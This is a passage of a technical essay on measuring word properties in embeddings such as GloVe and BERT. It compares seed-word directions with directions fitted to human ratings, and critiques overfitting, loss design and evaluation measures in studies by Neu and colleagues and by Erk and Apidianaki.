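None of these checks uses ratings of the words under study. In their work on English intransitive verbs (verbs without an object), Neu and colleagues instead chose the seeds that best predicted the data they wanted to explain.

Linguists divide intransitive verbs into unaccusative verbs, such as "freeze", and unergative verbs, such as "play". People accept "the frozen lake", but "the played child" sounds wrong. According to a long-standing theory, agentive verbs tend to be unergative and telic verbs tend to be unaccusative. Agentivity covers properties such as sentience, intention and the power to cause things. Telicity means that an event has a natural endpoint and leads to a particular state. Freezing ends when the water is frozen, but playing has no such endpoint.

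In 2024, Songhee Kim and colleagues tested this theory on 138 verbs. People rated how acceptable each verb was in three phrases like "the frozen lake", from 1 to 5. Kim's team also collected ratings of the verbs' agentivity and telicity. These ratings predicted the acceptability judgements poorly, and telicity was not significant in any of their models.

Neu and colleagues suspected that the ratings were the problem, so they replaced them with seed directions in GloVe. They added and removed candidate seed words, keeping each change that improved a linear regression's R² on the acceptability judgements. This table shows the words they kept and the rejected words they name.

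| End of the scale | Kept | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Agentive | think, you, he, she, causally | agent, deliberate, intentional, purpose, volition, active |
| Not agentive | affected | patient, stationary, it |
| Telic | result, effect, completely, fully, eventually | outcome, complete, entirely |
| Not telic | still, ongoing, being, acting | continuous, open-ended, unfolding |

The selection process rejected the most obvious seed words for agentivity. It also split some near-synonyms, keeping "result" but rejecting "outcome". In some cases, the rejected word may have added nothing to a word already on the list.

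Neu and colleagues then compared the seeds with the ratings in a more detailed model of the individual judgements. They estimated how well the model would predict each judgement after being fitted to all the others, using expected log predictive density, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to people's actual answers. The baseline was a null model that allows only for some participants giving higher scores than others. Using the seeds improved on this baseline by 755.4, and using the ratings improved on it by 233.2. Adding the ratings to the seeds gave a further improvement of only 3.8, with a standard deviation of 3.6.

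### Animacy and unreliable telicity ratings

For agentivity, Neu and colleagues attribute the seeds' advantage to animacy. "Snore", "sneeze" and "tremble" scored fairly high on the seed direction but low in the ratings, which asked how far a verb describes something people do actively or intentionally. Sneezing is involuntary, but the one who sneezes is usually a person, and the seeds "you", "he" and "she" normally refer to people. On this view, the grammar depends more on whether the subject is a living thing that can move than on whether it acts deliberately. That would also explain why "deliberate" and "intentional" made poor seeds.

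If so, the seeds measured a broader property than the ratings did. Neu and colleagues define agentivity to include sentience, so they can reasonably call the direction agentive. But the result then supports a link between grammar and animacy more clearly than one between grammar and intention.

One argument is that people found it hard to rate verbs for telicity in isolation. Raters disagreed more on only one other feature. In a separate dataset, where people judged whole events, 39.3% of verbs received different telicity ratings in different contexts, even counting only confident answers. A verb's GloVe vector combines many contexts, so it may reflect the verb's average telicity better than a rater's intuition does.

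Neu and colleagues also report a test-retest reliability of 0.506 for the telicity ratings, compared with 0.892 for the telicity seeds. This is weaker evidence, because the 95% interval for the ratings (−0.288 to 0.956) includes the seeds' figure. The researchers also estimated reliability by splitting the acceptability data in half, fitting a model to each half, and correlating the estimates for individual participants, rather than by having anyone rate the verbs' telicity twice.

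### Choosing seeds is a form of fitting

The comparison between 755.4 and 233.2 favours the seed words, because Neu and colleagues chose them using the same judgements they later scored them on. They did not tune the ratings in this way. The final model has only two predictors, one for each direction, but the search for seed words was far more flexible. The 30 words in the table allow about a billion combinations with at least one word at each end of both scales. Neu and colleagues changed the lists step by step and can only have tried a tiny fraction of these, but they kept the changes that suited these 138 verbs.

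Leaving out one judgement at a time doesn't solve the problem, because when the model predicts one person's judgement of "snore", it has already been fitted to other people's judgements of "snore", and the choice of seeds drew on all of them. The model also has no separate term for each verb, so it treats repeated judgements of a verb as independent evidence about the seeds. The stated uncertainty in the gains, 36.3 for the seeds and 21.8 for the ratings, is therefore probably too small. Neu and colleagues report no test that held out whole verbs.

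The seeds' advantage is probably not entirely an artefact, though. A direction for the ability to move, fitted to ratings of nouns with no verb judgements, improved on the null model by 444.6. This is close to the gain of 466.5 from the agentivity seeds alone and well above the 147.4 from the agentivity ratings, although the movement direction was the best of eight animacy directions. The telicity seeds alone had a larger gain than the agentivity seeds, 575.2 against 69.2 for the telicity ratings, but there is no similar check for them.

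A fair test would set aside whole verbs before anyone chose the seeds. In each round of five-fold cross-validation, a researcher would search for seeds from scratch and fit the regression on about 110 verbs, then predict every judgement of the other 28 or so. The test would also need to allow selection among the ratings, and the same procedure could pick the most predictive of the 72 features for which Kim and colleagues collected ratings. Running the seed search on candidate words unrelated to agentivity or telicity would also help show how much selection alone can improve the predictions.

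Erk and Apidianaki took similar precautions with objects. They held out whole words, tuned their methods' settings on six pairings, and left those six out of their main results. For the verbs, the simplest option may be to keep the 15 chosen seeds and collect judgements of new verbs.

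## Why a few dozen ratings do not fix a direction

Fitting a direction to ratings is even more flexible than searching for seed words, because every coordinate of the direction can take any value. With ratings for 50 cities and GloVe's 300 dimensions, a researcher can always find a direction that reproduces every rating exactly, even after shuffling the ratings among the cities.

### Counting equations and unknowns

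Let d be the number of dimensions and n the number of rated words. A direction f and an intercept b match the ratings exactly if

w · f + b = y

for every rated word, where w is the word's vector and y is its rating. The length of f does the stretching that turns projections into ratings, and b does the shifting. There are n equations, one per word, and d + 1 unknowns: the d coordinates of f and the intercept.

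Adding a 1 to the end of each word vector lets us treat the intercept like any other coordinate. The extended vectors can be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, only if n is at most d + 1. When they are independent, there is a solution for each rated word that gives that word a score of 1 and every other rated word a score of 0. Multiplying each solution by its word's rating and adding the results gives an exact fit to any ratings, including meaningless ones.

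If n is smaller than d + 1, there are infinitely many exact fits, which form a space of dimension d + 1 − n. With forty rated words in 300-dimensional GloVe, that space has 261 dimensions. This assumes independence, which rarely fails in practice with so few words, although two words with identical vectors and different ratings would rule out an exact fit.

Suppose a model has three dimensions, and a word's predicted danger rating is the dot product of its vector with f, without an intercept. If "tiger" is (2, 1, 0) with a rating of 5 and "dolphin" is (1, 2, 0) with a rating of 1, the first two coordinates of f have to be 3 and −1, since 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 and 3 − 2 × 1 = 1. Both animals have a 0 in the third coordinate, so every direction (3, −1, t) fits their ratings perfectly. But the predicted rating of a new word with a nonzero third coordinate depends on t.

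An unrated word, "wasp", at (1, 0, 2) has a score of 3 + 2t. The two ratings allow any value of t, so the wasp could score as more dangerous than the tiger (t above 1), safer than the dolphin (t below −1), or anywhere in between.

Swapping the ratings, so that the dolphin gets 5 and the tiger 1, also gives a perfect fit: (−1, 3, t).

### Perfect fits to real and scrambled ratings

Erk and Apidianaki ran the same comparison on the object ratings. They first fitted directions to all the ratings for each list and property, holding nothing out, and every fit was perfect. They then scrambled the ratings among the words and fitted again, and every fit was still perfect. They concluded that human ratings alone leave a direction underdetermined, and that their fitted directions were overfitting.

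Both results follow from the counting argument. The lists have at most 50 words, while even the smallest of the three models has 301 unknowns. A perfect fit to the real ratings is not evidence for or against the vectors containing the property, because it is possible in either case. Distinguishing the two cases requires testing on held-out words.

The table shows how many dimensions stay free in five-fold cross-validation. Erk and Apidianaki's style data consist of 1,160 words rated for complexity and 1,274 rated for formality.

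| Rated words | Training words per fit | GloVe (301 unknowns) | BERT-large and RoBERTa-large (1,025 unknowns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 27 to 40 | 261 to 274 free | 985 to 998 free |
| Complexity | about 928 | none free, 627 surplus equations | about 97 free |
| Formality | about 1,019 | none free, 718 surplus equations | about 6 free |

For the style words, GloVe gives far more equations than unknowns, so no direction can fit arbitrary ratings exactly. The best option is least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors and normally has a single solution. In BERT and RoBERTa, more than 900 ratings still don't determine the direction.

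A similar ambiguity arises with steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its output, for example to make it more formal. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different vectors have nearly the same effect on the output, so a vector that makes the output more formal need not be the model's own representation of formality.

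### What picks one solution

A computer still returns a single direction, so something other than the ratings must determine which one. With gradient descent, the starting point partly determines it. Gradient descent begins with a direction and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the errors. With squared errors, each adjustment is a weighted sum of the training words' vectors. In the example, "tiger" and "dolphin" both have a 0 in the third coordinate, so no adjustment changes t. If the method starts from (0, 0, −4), it ends at (3, −1, −4), which gives "wasp" a score of −5.

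Gruber and Avron (2024), in *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias*, prove that the final direction is the shortest exact fit plus the part of the starting point at right angles to all the training vectors, so an arbitrary start leads to an arbitrary solution. Erk and Apidianaki ran each fit three times to average out some randomness in their fitting method. If that randomness was in the starting direction, then with 40 words in GloVe it would have remained in about 260 dimensions.

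Starting from zero avoids this problem because there is no leftover part. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that gradient descent from zero ends at the smallest-norm solution, the exact fit with the shortest f. In the example, that fit is (3, −1, 0), and the wasp scores 3.

Ridge regression does not fit the ratings exactly, because it minimises the sum of the squared errors plus a penalty, λ times the squared length of f. A larger λ gives a shorter f and larger errors on the training words. As λ shrinks towards zero, the ridge solution approaches the smallest-norm solution.

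A researcher can also use seed words to choose among the exact fits, by taking the one nearest to a seed vector s. If s is (2, −2, 1), the squared distance from (3, −1, t) is 1 + 1 + (t − 1)², which is smallest at t = 1. The wasp then scores 5, the same as the tiger.

*Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) analyses this rule for a vector learned from related data instead of seed words. The solution equals the smallest-norm fit plus the part of s at right angles to the training vectors. The seeds therefore affect only the part of the direction that the ratings leave undetermined. The seed vector alone would have scored the tiger 2 and the dolphin −2, but fitting the ratings removes these errors.

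A ridge penalty can also pull towards the seeds by penalising the squared distance between f and s instead of the length of f. Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, give the solution for a general prior vector:

f = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ (Xᵀy + λs)

where the rows of X are the word vectors, y is the list of ratings and I is the identity matrix. Setting s to zero gives ordinary ridge regression. The next table applies all five rules to the example, with λ = 1 for the two ridge penalties.

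| Rule | Direction | Tiger | Dolphin | Wasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0, −4) | (3, −1, −4) | 5 | 1 | −5 |
| Smallest norm | (3, −1, 0) | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Ridge | (1.9, −0.1, 0) | 3.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Exact fit nearest to the seed vector | (3, −1, 1) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Ridge towards the seed vector | (2.9, −1.1, 1) | 4.7 | 0.7 | 4.9 |

The third coordinate is the same with and without the ridge penalty. Changing λ affects how closely f follows the ratings, but the part of f that the ratings don't determine always comes from the seed vector, or is zero if there isn't one.

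"Nearest" also depends on the length of s, which is arbitrary for a seed direction. Doubling s to (4, −4, 2) would change t to 2 and the wasp's score to 7. Erk and Apidianaki avoid this by measuring closeness as the cosine of the angle, which ignores length. The exact fit with the smallest angle to s has t = 1.25, so the wasp would score 5.5.

### Why error can peak when the numbers are nearly equal

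More ratings leave fewer dimensions free, but if the fit has to match every rating exactly, predictions can get much worse as the number of rated words approaches the number of dimensions.

In a two-dimensional example, again without an intercept, "crow" is at (1, 1) with a rating of 3, and "raven" is at (1, 1.1) with a rating of 3.2. The only direction that fits both ratings exactly is (1, 2), which gives "heron", at (2, 0), a score of 2. If the raters had given "raven" 3.5 instead, the only exact fit would be (−2, 5), and the score for "heron" would be −4. Because "crow" and "raven" have nearly the same vector, the fit needs large coordinates to produce a small difference between their scores, and these coordinates distort the scores of other words.

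A spare dimension removes most of this problem. Suppose the vectors become (1, 1, 0) for the crow, (1, 1.1, 1) for the raven and (2, 0, 0) for the heron. The smallest-norm solution can then fit a change in the raven's rating mostly through the third coordinate. Raising that rating from 3.2 to 3.5 changes the heron's score only from 3.00 to 2.97.

With many words, the problem comes from weighted sums of word vectors that nearly cancel out. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, explains that when the number of rated words, n, is just below the number of dimensions, d, a new word's vector is almost a weighted sum of the earlier ones. The fit has to use the small remaining part to match the new rating, including its noise. When n is well above d, an exact fit is no longer possible and the noise averages out.

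Theory gives an idea of the size of the peak. Suppose the coordinates of the word vectors are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, and ignore the intercept. Let P be the variance in the ratings that the best possible direction would predict, and U the variance that no direction can predict. According to a formula in Dar, LeJeune and Baraniuk (2021), *The Common Intuition to Transfer Learning Can Win or Lose*, the average squared error on new words for the smallest-norm solution is

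U (1 + n / (d − n − 1)) + P (1 − n / d)

when n is at most d − 2. When n is at least d + 2, the error of ordinary least squares is

U (1 + d / (n − d − 1)).

In the first formula, the P term shrinks as n grows, because more ratings capture more of the best direction. The U term grows without limit as n approaches d.

The following table assumes z-scored ratings with P = 0.8 and U = 0.2, so predicting the mean for every word gives an error of 1. The ridge columns use the corresponding large-sample formula with the best possible λ.

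| Training words | 300 dimensions, no penalty | 300 dimensions, best ridge | 1,024 dimensions, no penalty | 1,024 dimensions, best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 928 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 2.2 | 0.54 |
| 1,019 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 51 | 0.51 |

The number of formality words is almost exactly at the error peak for BERT and RoBERTa. In this idealised case, discarding half the ratings would reduce the error of an exact fit from 51 to 0.80, using 512 words. The 51 is an average raised by a few very bad fits, so a typical error would be smaller. A ridge penalty removes the peak because the fit no longer has to match the noise.

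These numbers are only a guide, because real word vectors have correlated coordinates with unequal variances. Still, having too few training words probably doesn't explain every weak result, since Erk and Apidianaki's fitted directions also predicted the style words badly in GloVe, where there are more than three training words for every unknown. Some other part of the procedure, such as how well the optimiser converged, must have contributed.

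### When a perfect fit still predicts well

Underdetermination affects the scores of new words only to the extent that those words vary along the free dimensions. In the first example, a word at (1.5, 1.5, 0) scores 3 whatever t is, because its vector is the average of the tiger's and the dolphin's. If "wasp" were (1, 0, 0.1), its score would be 3 + 0.1t, which stays close to 3 unless t is large. The smallest-norm solution sets t to zero, so it would do no harm here.

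Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, work out when the smallest-norm solution predicts well despite fitting noisy ratings exactly. The word vectors should vary strongly in a few directions that matter for prediction, and only slightly in a great many others. The ratings then determine the important part of f, while the fit to the noise is spread thinly over the unimportant directions. Up to a constant factor, noise adds

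U (k / n + n / R)

to the error, where k is the number of high-variance directions and R is the effective number of remaining ones. R equals their actual number if they all have the same variance, and is lower if some dominate. With 40 words and ten high-variance directions, the sum in brackets is at best 0.39 in a 300-dimensional space and 0.29 in a 1,024-dimensional one. Extra dimensions can therefore make an exact fit less sensitive to noise, even though they leave more of the direction undetermined.

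The property also has to depend on the high-variance directions. The smallest-norm rule favours these because a small coordinate of f along them produces large differences in score. If the property depends on a direction in which words hardly vary, the correct f has to be long, and the rule will tend to miss it. Hastie and colleagues find that when the correct direction lines up with the main directions of variation, the best ridge penalty can shrink to zero, making an exact fit the best choice. Without this alignment, a well-chosen ridge penalty always does better than an exact fit.

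Fitting without seeds can also work in practice, since Neu and colleagues' seedless method beat seed directions on held-out object words. It learned from the same small word lists, so its success must come from how it selects a direction.

In theory, cross-validation within the training words finds nearly the best λ when there are many training words. With 40 words it is less reliable, but the choice of λ also matters less. The table above shows no visible difference at that size between the smallest-norm solution and the best ridge penalty, because 40 words is far from the peak in error and the main problem is a lack of information.

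### When seed words help

Choosing a better penalty can't supply that information. Dar and colleagues point out that if the correct direction is equally likely to point any way, with normally distributed coordinates, no method that uses only the ratings has a lower average error than the best ridge solution. For 40 words in 300 dimensions, that error was 0.92 in the idealised case, barely better than predicting the mean. They also prove that penalising distance from a related vector can lower the error further, if that vector is accurate enough and closely enough related to the correct direction.

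For the exact fit nearest to a given seed vector, the formula for the average error is the same, except that the squared distance from the seed vector to the best direction replaces P. Without seeds, P is the squared distance from zero to the best direction, so the seeds help on average if the seed vector is closer to the best direction than zero is.

In Grand and colleagues' object study, the median correlation between a seed direction's projections and the ratings was 0.47. In the idealised case with 300 dimensions, a seed direction with that correlation has an error of 0.78 when scaled as well as possible. Forty ratings without seeds give an error of 0.92, and the exact fit to those ratings that is nearest to the scaled seed vector gives 0.73. Most of the improvement over predicting the mean therefore comes from the seeds, though the ratings also help.

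Bad seed words can make the error much worse than that of predicting the mean. The error rises to 1.6 if the seed vector is as long as the best direction but at right angles to it. A random starting point for gradient descent has the same effect, because it fills the free dimensions with an irrelevant vector. Lyu, Guo and Liu (2026), in *Transfer Learning for Moderate-Dimensional Ridge-Regularized Robust Linear Regression*, report that borrowing an estimate from another study can help or hurt, depending on how much the two studies differ. A researcher can limit the harm by using the training words to set the scale of the seed vector, since this will usually shrink an irrelevant vector towards zero.

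How the seeds enter the fit also matters. A researcher could treat the six seed words for an object property as extra rated words, with extreme ratings at either end. In GloVe, this adds six equations to the 40 and reduces the number of free dimensions from 261 to 255. Using the seed direction as a target instead determines all 261.

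## Experiments that combine ratings with seed words

Erk and Apidianaki tested both of these uses of seed words, separately and together, on the object ratings from Grand and colleagues. Neither use helped much alone, but combining them produced a large improvement. Some of that improvement comes from how Erk and Apidianaki measured accuracy. The separate uses may have helped little because of a scale factor in the loss, the quantity that the fit minimises.

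### The five methods

SEED is the ordinary seed direction d, and a word's score is its scalar projection, (w · d) / |d|.

FIT uses only ratings. It looks for a direction f, a scale c and an intercept b that minimise

J_f = Σ (w · f − c y − b)²

where the sum runs over the training words, w is a word's vector and y is its rating. If people rate a dolphin's danger at 2.1 and a tiger's at 4.9, the two words should project to 2.1c + b and 4.9c + b.

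FIT+SW uses the same loss but adds the seed words to the training words, with artificial ratings. Seeds for the high end get the highest real rating plus an offset, and seeds for the low end get the lowest real rating minus the same offset. If the ratings for size run from −1.8 to 2.2 and the offset is 0.5, "huge" gets 2.7 and "tiny" gets −2.3. The method adds the offset on the assumption that seed words should lie further out than any ordinary word.

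FIT+SD leaves the training words alone and adds a penalty for departing from the seed direction:

J = α J_f + (1 − α) J_d, where J_d = 1 − cos(d, f)

The penalty J_d is 0 when f points the same way as d, 1 when they are at right angles, and 2 when they are opposite. The mixing weight α sets the balance between ratings and seeds. The general formula can add up penalties for several seed directions, but a single averaged direction worked better.

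FIT+S combines the two, with the seed words in the training list and the seed direction as a target.

Erk and Apidianaki chose the settings on six pairings of a list with a property, such as cities by danger and animals by weight. The offset made no difference. For GloVe, the best α was 0.02 for FIT+SD and 0.05 for FIT+S. The ratings still matter at these small weights because J_f is a sum over all the training words, while J_d is a single number no larger than 2. With 40 words and a squared error of 1 for each, the ratings contribute 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 to the FIT+SD loss. A direction at right angles to the seeds contributes 0.98, so the two terms are about equally important. Longer lists give the ratings more influence at the same α, 25 times as much with 1,000 rated words as with 40.

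### A loss that can reach zero without the ratings

If c and b are free, J_f has a trivial minimum where f, c and b are all zero, because every term is then zero whatever the ratings are. Gradient descent starting from that point would never move. The paper does not explain how the fit avoids this solution or where f starts, so anyone reusing the method would need to check both in the released code.

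Starting somewhere else avoids the trivial solution but leaves a related problem. With 40 training words in GloVe, the solutions with zero loss form a space of 262 dimensions (300 coordinates plus c and b, minus 40 equations). Within it, the solutions with c = 0 form a subspace of 261 dimensions. In these solutions, f gives every training word the same score, so the direction contains no information from the ratings.

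Values of c close to zero also cause trouble. The rating predicted from a projection is (w · f − b) / c, so a small c magnifies every error. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the tiger was at (2, 1, 0) with a rating of 5, and the dolphin at (1, 2, 0) with a rating of 1. With c = 0.01 and b = 0, the direction (0.03, −0.01, 1) fits both ratings exactly, but it gives the wasp, at (1, 0, 2), a projection of 2.03 and therefore a predicted rating of 203.

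More ratings would not solve this. When the training words outnumber the unknowns, the trivial solution is normally the only one with zero loss. Gradient descent then shrinks f towards zero, fastest along the directions in which the words vary most. The remainder of f points in directions in which the words hardly differ, and these are unlikely to reflect the property.

A later result is consistent with this explanation. In *Evidence from property axes on the semantic correlates of split intransitivity*, Neu, Dillon and Erk (2026) tested FIT on 1,200 nouns that people had rated for aspects of animacy, such as the ability to think. Even four fifths of these nouns is more than three times the number of GloVe dimensions, so a lack of ratings can't be the problem. FIT still had a pairwise order accuracy of only 0.516 and a correlation of 0.05 with the ratings. A different loss, which compares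 words in pairs, raised the accuracy to 0.783 and the correlation to 0.789, so the vectors contained information that FIT failed to extract. If the released code leaves c free, that would also help explain why FIT did badly on the long lists of style words in GloVe.

### Results on objects

For each pairing, Erk and Apidianaki averaged extended pairwise order accuracy over the five cross-validation splits and the three runs of each fit. For the squared errors, they took the median because a few enormous values made the mean uninformative. This table gives the averages over the 50 pairings that they did not use to choose the settings.

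| Method | Extended order accuracy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.64 | over 1,000 |
| FIT | 0.54 | 113.2 |
| FIT+SW | 0.53 | 177.1 |
| FIT+SD | 0.65 | 89.6 |
| FIT+S | 0.80 | 0.7 |

FIT did only slightly better than chance, and adding the seeds as rated words did not help, as the counting argument suggests.

FIT's score of 0.54 on the extended measure is surprisingly low. With ten held-out words and 40 training words, a fit that puts every held-out word in the middle of the scale would score about 0.72. But FIT's squared error of 113 means that its predictions are off by about ten standard deviations, while most ratings lie within two standard deviations of the mean. Many held-out words must therefore have landed above or below all the training words. A word placed at random on one side or the other is in the right order with about half of the training words, so the extended measure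 gives FIT no advantage.

FIT+S beat SEED in all 50 pairings. The improvement averaged 27.3 percentage points in the 10 pairings where SEED did worst and 1.7 points in the 10 where SEED did best. The next table gives extended order accuracy for six of the pairings.

| List and property | SEED | FIT+SD | FIT+S |
|---|---|---|---|
| States by cost | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Clothing by cost | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
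| Clothing by wealth | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Animals by danger | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Sports by gender | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Names by gender | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Erk and Apidianaki conclude that human ratings help most when the seed direction performs badly, which is plausible because a bad direction leaves more to correct. A striking example is ranking states by cost, where the seed words alone had produced no useful order.

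### Animals by size and clothes by wealth

Erk and Apidianaki also published the full order of the held-out words for two pairings, using a single split with about two thirds of the words for fitting. Readers can use these lists to count correctly ordered pairs of held-out words, without the mixed pairs.

Among the 13 held-out animals, SEED ranked the chipmunk smallest and the monkey third smallest, although people had ranked them sixth and tenth smallest. It ranked the ant third largest, behind only the whale and the mammoth. Counting from the smallest, FIT+S moved the monkey to eleventh place, just below the whale and the mammoth, and the bee from seventh to second. It moved the ant down to sixth, still four places higher than people had ranked it. SEED ordered 49 of the 78 pairs of animals as people did (63%), and FIT+S ordered 64 as people did (82%).

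SEED also greatly overestimated the mammoth's size. Erk and Apidianaki suggest this is because "mammoth" is also an adjective meaning gigantic, and both senses share one GloVe vector.

In this split, the ratings made the ranking of clothes by wealth worse overall. The table gives the ranks of six of the 21 held-out garments, where 1 is the least wealthy and 21 is the most wealthy.

| Garment | People | SEED | FIT+S |
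|---|---|---|---|
| Sweatshirt | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Hat | 5 | 13 | 19 |
| Tights | 6 | 16 | 4 |
| Dress | 12 | 19 | 13 |
| Stockings | 15 | 18 | 7 |
| Tuxedo | 21 | 21 | 20 |

FIT+S corrected an overestimate of wealth for tights, but it moved stockings from three places too high to eight places too low. Erk and Apidianaki present both as corrections. FIT+S also moved the sweatshirt from nearly the right position to the middle of the list and made the hat's position worse. Overall, SEED ordered 166 of the 210 pairs correctly (79%), and FIT+S ordered 153 (73%).

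One split is weak evidence about the methods in general, and this one happened to favor the seed words. In cross-validation on the same pairing, SEED averaged only 0.62 on the extended measure, while FIT+S scored 0.82. The two comparisons differ, which is a reason to look at held-out pairs separately.

### Fitting the order instead of the ratings

Neu and colleagues replaced the squared-error loss with a ranking loss. Researchers mostly use property directions to put words in order, so they fitted the order directly. For each pair in which word B has a higher rating than word A, the loss is

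max(0, m − (s_B − s_A))

where s is a word's score, w · f, and m is a margin. The loss is zero when B scores higher than A by at least m. Otherwise, it equals the amount by which the gap falls short. Neu and colleagues set m to a fifth of the ratings' standard deviation, and used a random sample of the training pairs whose ratings differed by at least that much.

Suppose the margin is 0.2. If the tiger scores 1.0 and the dolphin 0.9, the loss is 0.1. If the dolphin scores 1.1 instead, the loss is 0.3, and if it scores 0.5, there is no loss.

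This loss avoids the trivial solution, because giving every word the same score results in a loss of m for every pair. It needs no scale to convert ratings into projections, and no intercept, because an intercept would cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. A direction that points the wrong way also has a high loss, but with free c, J_f is the same for f, c and b as for −f, −c and −b, so the projections can fit perfectly in reverse order.

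The ranking loss doesn't determine a unique direction, because with 40 words in 300 dimensions, infinitely many directions can separate every pair by the margin. The direction found therefore depends on the optimization procedure. If f starts at zero, the first step of gradient descent adds up the differences between the higher-rated and lower-rated words' vectors. This sum resembles a seed direction, but uses rated words instead of antonyms.

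In the three-dimensional example, the tiger minus the dolphin is (1, −1, 0). Starting from zero, a step of 0.1 gives the direction (0.1, −0.1, 0), which scores the tiger 0.1 and the dolphin −0.1. The gap is 0.2, so the loss is zero and the fit stops. The third coordinate, which the two ratings can't determine, is still zero. The paper doesn't give the starting point, but the results on short lists make a large random one unlikely, because it would have left an arbitrary component in the dimensions the ratings can't determine.

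Neu and colleagues tested the method on the object ratings, using GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and news text rather than the web text used in the earlier experiments. They tuned the margin and sample size on the same six pairings as Erk and Apidianaki.

| Method | Order accuracy, held-out pairs | Gain over seeds | Extended order accuracy | Gain over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed direction | 0.629 | | 0.631 | |
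| Ratings and seeds, squared errors | 0.701 | 0.072 | 0.779 | 0.148 |
| Ratings only, ranking loss | 0.703 | 0.074 | 0.797 | 0.166 |

The ranking loss matched the combined method on pairs of held-out words without using any seeds. The combined method needed seeds, since Neu and colleagues report that the squared-error loss "flounders" without a seed direction. In *Rating-based property axes*, Neu, Dillon and Erk have since made the seedless approach their main method for measuring properties of verbs. This approach only orders the words, so a researcher who needs predicted ratings still has to convert the scores.

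### How much of the gain comes from the extended measure

The gains from ratings are roughly twice as large on the extended measure, because the training words in the mixed pairs are already positioned according to their ratings. The ranking loss's small lead over the combined method also appears almost entirely on the extended measure, where it is 0.018, compared with 0.002 on held-out pairs.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate for normally distributed ratings. Suppose the fit places every training word exactly where its rating puts it, and its predictions for held-out words are on the right scale and account for a share R² of the variance. The expected accuracy is then

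- 1/2 + arcsin(R) / π for pairs of held-out words
- 3/4 + arcsin(R²) / (2π) for mixed pairs

with the angles in radians. This table combines them for ten held-out words and 40 training words.

| R² on held-out words | Held-out pairs | Mixed pairs | Extended accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

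Useless and rather good predictions therefore differ by only ten points on the extended measure. The formulas also agree well with the published results. FIT+S had a squared error of 0.7, which implies an R² of about 0.3 and an extended accuracy of 0.79; Erk and Apidianaki reported 0.80. The formulas give an accuracy of 0.68 on held-out pairs, close to the 0.701 that Neu and colleagues measured for the combined method.

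The largest gains also look smaller on held-out pairs. For clothing by cost, FIT+S had an extended accuracy of 0.76, against 0.48 for SEED. That 0.76 corresponds to about 0.63 on held-out pairs, so the real gain was probably closer to 15 points than 28. For states by cost, the FIT+S score of 0.83 corresponds to about 0.76, which is still 30 points above SEED.

The pattern of improvement is also partly an artefact. A seed direction at chance scores 0.50 on the extended measure, so replacing it with a fit that always guesses the middle would raise the score by 22 points. For names by gender, where SEED scored 0.87, the same replacement would lower the score a lot. Large gains where seeds fail are therefore weaker evidence for the ratings than they seem, although the 7-point average gain on held-out pairs shows that the ratings do help.

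Another reason for caution is that Erk and Apidianaki seem to have tested on the four pairings that Grand and colleagues dropped because raters barely agreed. They tuned on six pairings and tested on 50, which adds up to all 56 in the object study, and none of the four was among the six used for tuning. FIT+S beat SEED on these four too, although such ratings leave little for any method to predict. The extended measure can produce such a result without any real improvement. The four may also have been among the ten pairings with the worst seed directions, in which case they would affect the 27.3-point average.

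The printed formula for the measure also needs correcting before reuse, because it counts pairs of held-out words twice in the denominator. With ten held-out words and 40 training words, a perfect order would score only 0.91, and a random order would average 0.45. The paper's random baseline scored 0.49, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

### Squared errors above 1,000

Erk and Apidianaki report an average squared error of more than 1,000 for SEED. That is implausible if they used linear regression to convert its projections to ratings, as they say they did.

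If the projections don't help predict the ratings, a regression on 40 words has a slope close to zero and predicts nearly the mean, so the expected error is only about 1.05. For a seed direction with the median correlation of 0.47, the expected error is about 0.82. The regression slope can't exceed 1 divided by the standard deviation of the training projections, so an average error of 1,000 would require at least one held-out word to project about 30 standard deviations away from the training words.

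One possible explanation is that the regression was the wrong way round. Suppose it predicts projections from ratings, as the FIT loss does, and the researcher then reverses the formula to get ratings. For a correlation of r, the expected error becomes

(1 − r²) / r²

This is 3.5 for a correlation of 0.47, but 99 for 0.1 and about 1,100 for 0.03, so a few pairings with correlations near zero could dominate the average. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because SEED also had an error of 31.5 on word complexity in GloVe, where its order accuracy was high.

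Another possibility is that some of the projections were never converted. In a plot of the animal and clothing predictions, the SEED scores spread over a much wider range than the ratings, which a working regression would have prevented.

Either way, the reported errors do not compare SEED and FIT+S fairly. Erk and Apidianaki conclude that only FIT+S predicts ratings on the right scale, but a seed direction correctly converted to that scale would too. Its error would be around 0.8, compared with 0.7 for FIT+S, so adding ratings helps modestly. They also report that 97% of FIT+S runs had errors below 2, compared with 20% for FIT+SD, but this threshold is lenient, since predicting the mean for every word would usually meet it.

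### What the seed words may add to the target

Erk and Apidianaki don't explain why the two uses of seeds work together when neither helps much alone. The failure of FIT+SW is easier to explain, because six extra words leave most of the dimensions unconstrained, and an arbitrary component in those dimensions can overwhelm the prediction. The failure of FIT+SD is more surprising, since a target direction should constrain exactly those dimensions.

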